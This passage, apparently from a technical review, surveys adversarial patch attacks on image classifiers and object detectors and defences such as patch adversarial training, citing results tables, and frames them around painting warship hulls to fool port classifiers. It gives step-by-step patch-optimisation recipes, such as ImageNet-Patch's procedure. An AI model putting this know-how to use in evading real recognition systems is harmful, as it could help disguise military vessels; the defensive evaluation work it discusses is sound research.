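Multiplicative weights also favour the models that the attacker hasn't fooled yet. The 2026 patch attack in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* instead favours the detectors it has already fooled. It updates the weights by gradient descent on the total loss, which for a weighted sum means subtracting a small multiple of each detector's own loss from its weight. It then rescales the weights after each step.

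Suppose two detectors each have a weight of 0.5, and their losses are 0.2 and 0.8, so the patch mostly fools the first but not the second. With a step size of 0.1, the 2026 rule changes the weights to 0.53 and 0.47. Starting from the same weights, multiplicative weights with β = 0.1 and an attacker's score of one minus the loss gives 0.48 and 0.52. If nothing stopped the 2026 rule, it would eventually put all the weight on the detector that is easiest to fool.

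The rule had little effect. Without it, the detectors' mean average precision, a score for how well they find and label objects, was only 0.1 to 0.4 points higher. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs. That attack is also meant to fool unknown detectors, and failing to fool one surrogate model may not matter much for this purpose.

There is better evidence for favouring the resistant models when a patch has to fool every model in a known set. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the min-max objective to patches that hide people from detectors. The table gives the detectors' average precision for finding people in 288 test photographs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

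| Patch made against | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| YOLOv3 only | 32.9% | 85.7% |
| Faster R-CNN only | 80.3% | 51.0% |
| Both, with adaptive weights | 45.1% | 47.1% |

The joint patch is about 12 points less effective against YOLOv3 than the specialised patch, but it works on both detectors. It even outperforms the patch made for Faster R-CNN alone, which suggests that the search for that patch did not find the best one. Tan and colleagues also tried five sets of fixed weights for the same pair, but one run failed to converge and the others produced patches that overfitted. For the closely related YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, a plain average did almost as well as adaptive weights, so the choice of weights seems to matter most when the models differ.

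### When both sides randomise

Perdomo and Singer give the learner a finite set of classifiers. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues let her draw from an infinite set, such as all possible weights of a neural network. They prove that it then doesn't matter who commits first, provided both sides can randomise. The lowest error rate the learner can guarantee against an attacker who knows the distribution she draws from equals the highest an attacker can force without knowing her classifier. The proof requires a bounded loss and a mild continuity condition. Under these conditions, strategies exist that are arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, and with a finite set of classifiers there is an exact equilibrium.

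In their example, ships sit on a line. Half are civilian, at 0, and the other half are military, split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker can move each ship by up to 1. One classifier labels a ship military only below −½, and the other only above +½. After the attack, either classifier alone is wrong on every ship. If the learner flips a coin between them, the error rate drops to 75%, because the attacker can fool at most one of the two on each civilian ship.

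If the attacker always moves the civilian ships to +1, the learner can switch to the classifier that answers "military" only on the left, and the error rate falls to 50%. If he flips a coin to choose between left and right, the error rate stays at 75% whatever odds she uses to pick a classifier. This is an equilibrium only if the learner is limited to these two classifiers, because a classifier that always answered "civilian" would be wrong on 50% of the ships.

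Meunier and colleagues also point out that an attacker who knows how likely the learner is to use each classifier doesn't need to randomise, because for each image some single change does at least as well as any random mixture of changes. Randomising helps the attacker only against a learner who can respond to his choice.

The theorem doesn't establish how much a learner gains in practice. When Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, robust accuracy was only a little over one percentage point higher than with a single adversarially trained network. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one.

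### From one image to a universal patch

The theorems of Perdomo and Singer and of Meunier and colleagues, and the test by Wang and colleagues on four classifiers of digits, all concern small changes that the attacker computes separately for each image. The game therefore splits into a separate game for each image. The game doesn't split this way for a universal patch, because a patch that works better on one photograph may work worse on another. The attacker's score against a classifier is then the share of photographs on which the patch fools it. Multiplicative weights still apply, since the method accepts any score between 0 and 1.

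However, the best response becomes much harder to find across many photographs. Four classifiers with two classes have 16 combinations of answers on one photograph but 2²⁰⁰⁰ on the 500 photographs that the Norwegian group used. If the classifiers are linear, the problem for gradient descent is still convex, because the pixels of the attacked photograph depend linearly on those of the patch. But the condition in Perdomo and Singer's theorem would hold only if one patch fooled every classifier on every photograph and at every position.

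Wang and colleagues measured how quickly this becomes unrealistic, using faint changes and one classifier at a time. They divided CIFAR-10 images into groups and computed one change for each group. When the images were weighted equally, the change fooled a VGG-16 network on both images in 82.6% of pairs, but on all ten images in only 22.4% of groups of ten. Giving more weight to the resistant images raised the 22.4% to 30.8%, but lowered the share of individual images that fooled the network from 85.9% to 79.1%.

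A ship's crew would usually prefer the higher share of individual images, since a patch that works on most photographs is useful even if it fails on a few. That suggests taking the worst case over the classifiers but the average over the photographs:

max over p of min over m of E[ attacker's score against model m on A(p, x, l, t) ]

Choosing patterns at random is harder with paint. An attacker who alters digital images can draw a new pattern for each one, but a hull carries the same pattern in every photograph until someone repaints it. A navy could randomise between ships by painting its frigates differently. Even then, a port that has identified a particular frigate by other means can find out which of its classifiers still recognise it. In the example where each pattern fools two of three classifiers, relying on the one that isn't fooled would raise the port's accuracy on that ship from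 one in three to 100%.

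## Do patterns made against undefended models also fool defended ones?

Patterns made against undefended models cause errors in adversarially trained ones, but they rarely produce the wrong answer the attacker wants. Such patterns are the least demanding test of a defence, because the attacker never computes a gradient through it. Brown and colleagues tried a patch on a network they had not used to train it, but that network had no defence. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023) tried ten ready-made patches on 127 networks, some of them adversarially trained.

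### How ImageNet-Patch makes its patches

To test a network against patches properly, a defender has to optimise new patches against that network. This takes a lot of computation and careful tuning, so Pintor and colleagues did the optimisation once and published the result for others to use. Their surrogate models were three undefended ImageNet networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. They made each patch as follows:

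1. Fill a square of 50 by 50 pixels with random values. The photographs measure 224 by 224 pixels, so the patch covers about 5% of each.
2. Take 20 photographs from 20 different classes, none of them the target class. Paste the patch onto each one, turned by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted by up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction.
3. Compute each network's loss for the target class on each photograph, and average the gradients over all networks and photographs.
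4. Move the patch's pixels one step in the direction that lowers the average loss. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 5,000 rounds.

Each of the ten patches has a different target class, such as banana, cup or electric guitar. Pintor and colleagues pasted each patch onto 5,000 other photographs, which gave 50,000 attacked images.

The average weights the three networks equally, but the patches fooled some more often than others. SqueezeNet classified 61% of the attacked images as the target class, ResNet-18 43% and AlexNet 26%.

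### Adversarially trained networks against standard ones

Pintor and colleagues give detailed results for 15 networks in five groups of three. The table shows the average for each group.

| Group | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target class given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates used to make the patches | 61.3% | 16.5% | 43.2% |
| Standard training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 7.1% |
| Adversarial training | 60.0% | 45.5% | 0.4% |
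| Training on varied or distorted images | 67.3% | 43.9% | 5.0% |
| Training on far more images | 79.5% | 66.9% | 4.7% |

Adversarial training looks like an almost complete defence when judged by how often networks predict the target class. The adversarially trained networks ranked the target among even their five most likely classes on only 2% of images, compared with 24% for the standard networks.

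Judged by accuracy, the protection is much weaker. With the patches, the adversarially trained networks lost about a quarter of their correct answers and the standard networks lost about a third. But the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than the standard ones to begin with, and they remained slightly less accurate on patched images.

Some of these errors may have little to do with the optimisation, since any square of this size can hide part of an object. Pintor and colleagues also tested random patches, and found that a network's accuracy on clean images predicted its accuracy with a random patch almost perfectly. Clean accuracy was a weaker predictor for the optimised patches. The adversarially trained networks did better against the optimised patches than their clean accuracy suggested, so adversarial training seems to help a little.

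The table may understate how much adversarial training helped. All three adversarially trained networks were ResNet-50s, while the standard group contained no ResNet. One of the surrogates was a ResNet-18, and patterns often transfer better between networks of the same family, as Poursaeed and colleagues found with VGG networks. The adversarially trained group may therefore have faced a harder test.

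Two of the three networks trained on far more images had the highest accuracy under attack, 73% and 77%, without adversarial training. The third network's accuracy fell from 74% to 51%, so extra data doesn't reliably protect a network either. The general pattern held in the wider test of all 127 networks, which came from two public collections.

Pintor and colleagues think defences have become too specialised in resisting faint changes that stay within a fixed limit per pixel. A patch far exceeds that limit within its small region. Networks trained on patches are a different case, and so are attacks re-optimised against such networks.

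It's hard to apply either measure to ships. A classifier with two classes can only mislabel a frigate as "civilian", so the navy doesn't need to steer it towards one class out of a thousand, which would make the accuracy figures the relevant ones. But many ImageNet classes resemble each other, and some of the errors may be confusions between similar objects, which are easier to cause than confusion between a warship and a cruise ship.

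### The printed patches

Pintor and colleagues also printed the ten patches and photographed each with a joystick, a sandal and a lemon in three positions, for a total of 90 photographs. The adversarially trained networks predicted the target class on only two to four of them, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that the printed patches had little or no effect on these networks.

That is true only of the target class. Average accuracy fell by more than half in both groups, from 36% to 17% for the adversarially trained networks and from 64% to 26% for the standard networks.

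With only three objects, these figures depend heavily on whether a network recognises a particular joystick or lemon in the first place. Pintor and colleagues don't describe a control with an unoptimised printed pattern, like the checkerboard the Norwegian group put on its frigates, so the trial can't separate the effect of the attack from that of covering the object. However, one of the networks trained on far more images classified all 90 photographs correctly, so covering alone doesn't make the objects unrecognisable.

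### Why the result is only an upper limit

Pintor and colleagues call their evaluation "quick yet approximate". It is quick because a defender only has to run the finished images through her network and count the errors. It is approximate because nobody optimised the patches against that network. If p̂ is a ready-made patch, then

min over p of accuracy(p) ≤ accuracy(p̂)

where the minimum runs over all patches of the permitted size. A network that is right on 45% of images with p̂ is right on *at most* 45% with the worst patch, and the true figure could be close to zero. A low score therefore proves that a network is vulnerable, but a high score doesn't prove that it is robust.

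ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, two undefended networks in the study, are both 69.7% accurate on clean images. The patches lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 28.9% but GoogLeNet's only to 46.9%. Pintor and colleagues had used ResNet-18's gradients to make the patches, but not GoogLeNet's. Some of the difference may come from the architectures, but an attacker who also used GoogLeNet's gradients would very likely lower its accuracy further.

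The three adversarially trained networks scored between 38.5% and 49.5%, similar to GoogLeNet. A defender can't tell from these figures alone whether such a network resists patches or just wasn't among the surrogates.

The patches could probably be stronger, too. Pintor and colleagues used one attack method and only 20 photographs per patch. Mopuri and colleagues found that more training images made their universal patterns much more effective, although those patterns were faint changes across the whole image. Pintor and colleagues recommend their benchmark as a first screening and say that attacking the target network directly gives a more accurate result. In the first version of their paper, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) also suggested using the finished patches as a starting point for other attacks. A defender could then continue optimising the patches on her own network, which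 would take less computation than starting from random pixels and would make the attack adaptive.

### A generator against a secret network

Before ImageNet-Patch existed, researchers had tested generators against defended classifiers, but those generators made faint changes to the whole image. An early example is AdvGAN (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018). Its generator takes an image and outputs a change to it, and feedback from a second network, the discriminator, trains the generator to make the changed images look like ordinary ones.

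Mądry's group adversarially trained a classifier of handwritten digits, kept its weights secret and invited others to attack it. AdvGAN ranked first among the black-box attacks, but the classifier still labelled 92.76% of the attacked digits correctly. It had the advantage of being trained on the kind of faint changes that the contest allowed, whereas the networks in ImageNet-Patch had not been trained on the kind of attack they faced.

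Xiao and colleagues also ran tests in which the generator had access to the target model during training. That access makes the attacker stronger, so the success rates can't be compared with the contest result. The 92.76% accuracy is again an upper limit, since the attackers could not use the secret network's gradients.

### Leaving one detector out

A more recent study, *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), lets us compare transferred and direct attacks on the same models. The researchers attacked detectors that decide whether a picture is real or AI-generated, a two-class problem like telling military from civilian ships. They computed a separate change for each picture by projected gradient descent on the average loss of several detectors. The changes are faint to moderate and cover the whole image.

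They used seven detectors, and attacked each one in three ways: directly, through one other detector, and through the other six together. The table gives the results when each pixel could change by up to 16/255. The measure is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI-generated picture a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value of zero means that the detector ranks every pair the wrong way round. (CLIP and ConvNeXt are pre-trained image networks on which some of the detectors build.)

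| Detector | Direct attack | Attack through one other detector | Attack through the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 0.01 to 0.95 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, finer detail kept | 0.00 | 0.06 to 0.93 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, reads 9-by-9-pixel squares | 0.00 | 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.36 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.03 | 0.08 to 0.85 | 0.20 |
| CLIP, trained with reconstructed images | 0.00 | 0.03 to 0.70 | 0.02 |
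| CLIP, final features only | 0.00 | 0.08 to 0.88 | 0.12 |
| CLIP, intermediate features too | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.68 | 0.05 |

A single surrogate works well only if the attacker happens to choose a suitable one. Changes made against one CLIP detector fooled the other CLIP detectors but barely affected the first two ResNet-50s, which were very vulnerable to changes made against each other. Attacking six detectors together removes most of this guesswork, and every detector left out of the attack fell well below 0.5.

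A transfer test can make a model look more robust than it is. The third ResNet-50 scored 0.36 on patterns made against the other six models, the highest of the seven, so a transfer test would rank it as the most robust. A direct attack lowered its score to 0.00, as low as any of the others.

Leaving out one detector of seven is a fairly easy test for the attacker, because detectors similar to the target remain among the surrogates. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore also attacked all seven together and tested the resulting patterns on nine other detectors. At the same limit of 16/255, four simple classifiers built on other pre-trained networks fell from 0.82–0.89 to 0.65–0.75. Five detectors from other research groups varied much more. One fell from 0.78 to 0.15, another fell from 0.93 to 0.34, and the other three stayed between 0.56 and 0.67.

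For some of the nine, the transferred attack may have been little more effective than random noise. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered the scores of the original seven by 10% to 16% on average, depending on the size limit. The most resistant of the four simple classifiers lost 13% under the transferred attack. But all seven detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues attacked directly collapsed, so there is little reason to expect that classifier to withstand an attack that uses its own gradients.

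Eddoubi and colleagues describe none of these detectors as adversarially trained, so the study doesn't test that defence. It measures how much a model's apparent robustness depends on the attacker's choice of surrogates. They say that a robust detector must pass their benchmark, but that passing doesn't prove robustness, since the detector could still fail against a direct attack or different surrogates.

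### Better searches on the same surrogates

The result of a transfer test also depends on how long the attacker optimises the pattern. After too many steps, the pattern starts to rely on quirks of the surrogates that other models don't share, so Eddoubi and colleagues stopped after ten.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, try to avoid the problem by changing the objective. They too work with faint, image-wide changes, and they accept any wrong answer. Their attacker minimises a loss L that is low when the surrogate is badly wrong, plus a penalty for unstable solutions:

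L + λ · [β · Ψ₀ + (1 − β) · Ψ₁]

Ψ₀ is the largest increase in L within a small distance of the attacked image. Ψ₁ is the steepest gradient within that distance, multiplied by the distance. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and β sets the balance between its two parts. The idea is that a change that works only at one exact point on the surrogate is unlikely to work on another model, whose loss will differ slightly there. Zhang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model that fits its training data too closely does badly on new data.

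They argue that either part of the penalty can fail alone, because a search that checks only Ψ₀ can get stuck in a poor region if the distance is too small, and one that checks only Ψ₁ can settle in a small flat area with steep surroundings. They report that the combined method transfers better across network architectures than six earlier attacks. They also planned to test it against defended targets, including adversarially trained networks. One of these defences trains a network on adversarial examples made against several other models, which prepares it for transferred attacks in particular.

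A network's score on a transfer test can go out of date, because an attacker with a better search can use the same surrogates to lower the unchanged network's robust accuracy.

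## Does training on patches hold when the attacker optimises again?

Training on patches protects image classifiers fairly well against newly optimised patches of the same size. The protection shrinks when the attacker searches for longer, enlarges the patch or moves it somewhere new. Results on object detectors are more mixed, and in one study the training made almost no difference against an attacker who optimised a new patch from scratch.

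The adversarially trained networks in ImageNet-Patch had trained only on faint changes, and Pintor and colleagues didn't optimise their patches against those networks. In a proper test of patch training, the network trains on patches, and the attacker then optimises new patches using gradients computed through the trained network.

### Faint changes are poor preparation for patches

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) first checked whether training on faint, image-wide changes helps against attacks that someone could carry out with a printer. One attack fools a face recogniser by putting a pattern on glasses frames, which cover about 6.5% of the photograph. Another puts small rectangular stickers on a stop sign. Both were simulated on digital photographs, and any wrong answer from the classifier counted as a success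 for the attacker.

Training on faint changes helped only a little. The best face recogniser trained this way was right on fewer than 40% of the photographs under a strong glasses attack, and on fewer than 70% without an attack. On 40 stop signs with stickers, the undefended classifier was right 25% of the time, and the best one trained on faint changes was right 42.5% of the time. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, reached 62.5% on the stop signs, but its accuracy against the glasses often dropped to nearly zero.

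The training did protect against the kind of attack it was designed for, though. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, a face recogniser trained on faint changes that gradually grew larger identified 74% of photographs correctly, while the undefended one identified none. Wu and colleagues therefore blame the mismatch between the two kinds of attack.

### Training on rectangles

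As an alternative, Wu and colleagues train the classifier on rectangular occlusion attacks, in which the attacker chooses both the position and the content of a rectangle:

1. Place a plain grey rectangle at many positions in the image (every fifth pixel for faces, every second for traffic signs) and compute the loss at each.
2. Keep the position with the highest loss.
3. Run projected gradient descent on the pixels inside the rectangle, leaving the rest of the image alone.
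4. Train the classifier to give the correct answer on the result.

Searching for the position first saves a lot of computation, because the trainer runs the gradient search once instead of at every position. But the position search uses a grey rectangle, so it can miss a place where grey is harmless and an optimised pattern isn't. A faster variant computes the gradient of the loss once for the whole image, adds up its squared values inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the positions with the largest sums (30 for faces).

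The next table shows how well the face recognisers did against universal patches of different sizes. Both rectangles used in training covered about 10% of the photograph.

| Training | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Faint changes | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
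| Rectangles, 100 by 50 pixels | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Rectangles, 70 by 70 pixels | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

Training on rectangles protected the recognisers against patches up to one and a half times the training size. Most of the protection was gone at two and a half times the training size, though a square that large can also hide much of a face. Training on faint changes made the recogniser more vulnerable to small patches than it was with no defence.

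These patches were a fairly mild test. Wu and colleagues placed them at random, whereas the training rectangles were at the most damaging position the search could find. They also optimised each patch to make the recogniser output one particular person's identity, and a patch optimised to cause any wrong answer could have lowered accuracy further.

A difference in shape between the training patch and the attack did less harm than a difference in size. The stop-sign classifier was trained on single squares of 7 by 7 pixels, about 5% of the image, but still classified 90.5% of the signs correctly when the attack used several small stickers at fixed places. Training on rectangles of 10 by 5 pixels with the same settings gave 82.5%, so the choice of training shape mattered somewhat. It matters for ships too, because a navy would paint an area that follows the hull and so isn't a neat rectangle.

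With the thorough search for positions, the protection lowered accuracy on the full set of unattacked traffic signs from 98.7% to 92.5%. With the faster search, accuracy fell less, to 95.8%, but the classifier correctly identified only 84% of the stop signs with stickers.

### Moving the patch during the search

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, optimise a patch's position and content together. They point out that Wu and colleagues tested only universal patches in their patch attack, and use image-specific patches instead, which can do more damage. Their attack starts with a square of random pixels at a random position. After each gradient step on the pixels, it tries shifting the square two pixels up, down, left and right, and makes the shift that raises the loss most, or leaves the square in place if none does. A faster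 version tries only one random direction per step.

Rao and colleagues trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, putting such a patch on half the images in each batch and leaving the other half clean. The patches measured 8 by 8 pixels on images of 32 by 32, which is 6.25% of the area, and had to stay outside the central 10 by 10 pixels so that they didn't hide the object. After training, they attacked each network again with the four-direction search. They made 33 attempts per image and counted the attack on that image as successful if any attempt worked.

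| Patches in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random pixels, random position | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Optimised, fixed position | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| Optimised, random position | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Optimised, one direction tried per step | 91.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
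| Optimised, four directions tried per step | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

Training on patches barely reduced accuracy on clean images here, whereas training on faint changes usually reduces it more. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images differ so much from clean ones that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with classifying the clean images.

In the fixed-position row, the classifier was trained with the patch always in the same place. On traffic signs, it classified 97% of the images correctly when the attacker used that place, but only 6% when the patch could move. A defender who tested only the fixed position would have missed this failure.

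How long the attacker optimises matters nearly as much. When the attacker had three attempts per image, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained on optimised patches at random positions was right on 82% of images after 100 steps of optimisation, but on only 43% after 1,000. Its training patches had been optimised for 25 steps. Even the best CIFAR-10 classifier in the table, which was right on 76% of images under an attack of 50 steps and three attempts, did 21 points worse under the full attack.

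It's less clear that moving the patch is the best use of a defender's computing time. Each extra direction requires another run of the network, so Rao and colleagues also compared the methods at a fixed 50 runs per attack. On CIFAR-10, training with random positions and 50 steps gave 64.3% robust accuracy against the four-direction attack. Training with four directions allowed only ten steps and gave 43.5%. The 64.3% is higher than the best figure in the table, which took more computation. On traffic signs, trying one direction per step still did best, with 89.6% against 80% for random positions. Whether a defender gains more from better positions or better patterns seems to depend on the images.

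The patches in these attacks on the trained classifiers always had the same size and shape as those used in training. Rao and colleagues varied the patch size only against an undefended classifier. They also kept every patch away from the centre of the image, in training and in testing. A painted hull is usually near the middle of a photograph of a ship, and the pattern lies on the ship itself, so even the 89% on traffic signs can't be assumed to apply to painted ships.

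The same training also helped against universal patches. For patches aimed at one class of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 25.2% without patch training to 90.9% with the four-direction version.

### Keeping a stock of universal patches up to date

A defender who expects universal patches would ideally recompute the best one each time the classifier's weights change. A patch for one image takes a few gradient steps, but a universal patch needs many steps over many images and positions. In the final tests of *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021), a single attack took 2,500 steps with 64 images each. Repeating that after every weight update would make training impractically slow.

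Defenders had tried two main shortcuts before. They could compute universal patches only now and then, but the classifier may then learn to resist those particular patches and little else. Or they could improve a patch a little at each training step, which saves time but produces weaker attacks. Metzen and colleagues build on the second idea. One update changes the classifier only slightly, so a patch that worked before the update should need only a small correction afterwards. They store 1,000 patches and use them as starting points, repeating these steps for each training image:

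1. Draw five stored patches at random, give each a random position, and keep the one with the highest loss on this image.
2. Improve the patch with five gradient steps on the image.
3. Update the classifier on the image with the improved patch.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one:

stored patch ← 0.75 · stored patch + 0.25 · improved patch

If a stored pixel has brightness 0.40 and the improved one 0.60, the new stored value is 0.45. Moving only part of the way limits the influence of any one image, so the stored patch gradually comes to contain what works on most images. Each stored patch also has its own target class and step size, which helps keep the patches from all becoming the same pattern.

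Metzen and colleagues tested the method on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The patches covered 14% of the image and had the same size and range of positions in training and testing. For the test, the researchers optimised new patches against each finished classifier rather than testing with the stored ones. They used four attacks. One started from random pixels, one from pieces of real photographs, one searched only smooth patterns, and one continued from patches that had worked earlier in training.

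| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack from random pixels | Worst of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| New patch for each image, five steps | 57% | 6% | 6% |
| One stored patch, one step at a time | 49% | 41% | 9% |
| 1,000 stored patches, started as random pixels | 58% | 56% | 23% |
| 1,000 stored patches, started as photographs | 59% | 56% | 53% |

The classifier trained with one stored patch looks fairly robust when the attacker starts from random pixels, but starting from a piece of a photograph brought it down to 9%. The two versions trained with 1,000 patches do equally well against the first attack but differ by 30 points on the worst of the four attacks. Again, a defender who ran only one kind of search could have reached the wrong conclusion.

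The second row probably doesn't contradict the rule that resistance to image-specific patches brings resistance to universal ones, because the rule applies to the best patch for each image. Five optimisation steps from a fresh start probably don't come close to finding that patch, so the classifier never learned to resist strong patches of either kind. Rao and colleagues used 25 steps and a much smaller patch, which may be why their image-specific training also protected against universal patches.

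Meta adversarial training took about two days on one graphics processor, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training. Metzen and colleagues also applied it to a traffic-light detector, with patches covering 0.45% of each image. New universal patches lowered the ordinary detector's mean average precision from 41% to 9%, but lowered that of the best patch-trained version only from 41% to 38%.

### Detectors that learn a fixed set of patches

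More recent work on patch training mostly concerns object detectors, whose scores don't translate directly into accuracies for a classifier.

Making enough patches to train on can take a long time. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) needed 49 hours to optimise a single patch for YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on their full set of images. Their method, Incremental Patch Generation, optimises each patch on a small random sample of images, then uses it as the starting point for the next patch, with a new sample. This produced 25 patches in 113 hours, about 11 times as many per hour. These patches were slightly weaker, hiding 60% of objects on average, compared with 67% for the patch optimised on the full set.

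Lee and colleagues then trained the detector on images with 50 such patches, mixed half and half with clean images. The patches stayed the same while the detector changed, so this isn't adversarial training in the strict sense. The patches hid 62.1% of objects before training and 16.2% afterwards. But when Lee and colleagues ran their attack again on the trained detector, the new patches hid 58.8%.

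The training removed most of the effect of the known patches, but only about three percentage points of the effect of new ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that it significantly improves the detector's inherent robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the result for new patches. The new patches came from the same kind of attack as the old ones, so a mismatch in size or shape doesn't obviously explain the small improvement.

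Oddly, the trained detector also had a higher mean average precision on images with known patches (75.5%) than on clean images (46.8%), although a patch should make objects harder to find. Perhaps the detector had learned that a patch marks the place of an object, or the two test sets weren't comparable. Either way, the low figure of 16.2% may be a poor measure of how well it recognises a partly covered object.

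A defender can respond to new patches by training on those too. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They optimised patches to hide people from YOLOv10, trained the detector on them, then optimised new patches against the trained detector, and repeated this for several rounds. In each round they made either one or three patches for training, and either discarded the older patches or kept them all. For testing, they optimised four more patches against each detector and left these out of the training.

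Training on one new patch at a time worked poorly. Plain grey squares reduced the detector's average precision for people from 59% to 52%, and the optimised patches lowered it by another 10 percentage points on average across the rounds, and by up to 16. With three patches per round, the detector resisted the latest attack better but lost some of its resistance to patches from the round before. Keeping all the older patches in the training set solved this problem. Bayer and colleagues still conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough to secure such a detector.

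Some of the remaining damage may come from differences between how Bayer and colleagues trained and tested the detector. In training, the patch was 75% to 90% as wide as the shorter side of the box around a person, and could sit anywhere in the box. In the main test, it was 50% as wide and sat in the centre. They also gave each person in training only a one-in-four chance of getting a patch, because too many patches could lead the detector to associate people with patches.

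### Patches larger than those in training

Training on larger patches can make a detector more vulnerable. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to protect detectors against adversarial textures, which are patterns that cover most of a person's clothing. Training on small patches alone gave poor protection against these textures, but doubling the patch size in training made the detector less robust against several attacks. The researchers suspect that the network lacked the capacity to learn from such strong attacks, and that a large patch can destroy all the information about the object underneath.

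Patch-based composite adversarial training combines a small patch with a faint change to the whole image. The method places a square at random inside the box around each object, divides the square into a grid and computes the gradient. It keeps the strong pattern only in the half of the cells with the largest gradients. It then changes every pixel by at most 4/255, so that the detector also trains on disturbances outside the patch but can still detect the object. A single backward pass supplies the gradients for both the attack and the weights, so the training takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

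With this training, a Faster R-CNN detector kept an average precision of 60.2% for finding people under one texture attack and 56.4% under another. The first figure is almost 30 percentage points higher than the best earlier defence achieved. Li and colleagues describe these tests as adaptive, and the defence helped even though they deliberately used textures that differed from the training patches in size, shape and position. Wu and colleagues found that training only on faint changes did little, but such changes seem useful as a supplement to patches.

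Enlarging the patch can also defeat defences that don't rely on patch training. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) examines a filter that dampens abnormal signals inside a Faster R-CNN detector. The experiment enlarged the patch on each person but kept its resolution at 300 by 300 pixels, so the attacker had no more values to optimise. The attacker optimised the strongest patch with the filter in place. Once that patch was one and a half times its usual width, the detector did no better against it with the filter than without.

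### Several patch-trained models at once

None of these studies optimised one patch against several patch-trained models together, and no other published study appears to have done so. Each attack used the gradients of one finished model. For a defender with several patch-trained classifiers, however, the existing results are more useful than they may seem. If p₁₂₃ is a patch made jointly against three classifiers, then for each classifier m

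accuracyₘ(p₁₂₃) ≥ min over p of accuracyₘ(p)

where the minimum covers all patches of the same size at the permitted positions. A joint patch can't do more damage to any one classifier than the best patch made for that classifier alone. A classifier that really keeps 53% accuracy against every universal patch of a certain size will keep at least 53% against a joint one.

Measured accuracy may overstate how well a classifier resists patches, because the search may have missed the best patch. Optimising against several models can even help the search find better patterns, as it did for Tan and colleagues with Faster R-CNN.

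Patch training may even give the attacker better surrogate models. Bayer and colleagues found that patches made against patch-trained detectors did more damage, on average across the detectors in their contest, than patches made against the original detector. They also report that these later patches generalise better to models they weren't optimised against. An attacker with access to several patch-trained models could combine their gradients, as Løkken and colleagues did with undefended ship classifiers, and might find patches that the single-model tests missed.

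## Does training a classifier alongside a patch generator protect it?

Training a classifier alongside a patch generator makes it much harder to steer the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer, but newly optimised patches, especially large ones, still cause many errors. In tests on object detectors, the method mostly failed against new patches. The main risk is that the classifier is trained only on patterns its own generator produces, so a poor generator can result in a classifier that looks robust but isn't.

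### Why train with a generator?

A trained generator outputs a universal patch in less than a second, whereas Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020), in *Vax-a-Net*, put the time to optimise one at several minutes. When the classifier changes slightly, the trainer adjusts the generator's weights slightly, much as Metzen and colleagues adjusted their stored patches.

A trained generator is also much faster for image-specific patches. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) used one to attack 470 photographs of faces in 2.8 seconds. Projected gradient descent took 108 seconds, and the rectangle attack that Wu and colleagues used for training took 129 or 249 seconds, depending on how it searched for the rectangle's position. These times exclude the generator's training, which has to continue as long as the classifier keeps changing.

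### How Vax-a-Net works

Gittings and colleagues started with three networks already trained on ImageNet: VGG-19, Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. They trained each one alongside a generator as follows:

1. The generator turns random numbers and a target class, such as "wallaby", into a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. One generator can therefore make patches for many classes.
2. The program cuts the patch into a circle, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the image and pastes it at a random position. All these operations are differentiable, so the gradient can pass from the classifier's answer back to the generator.
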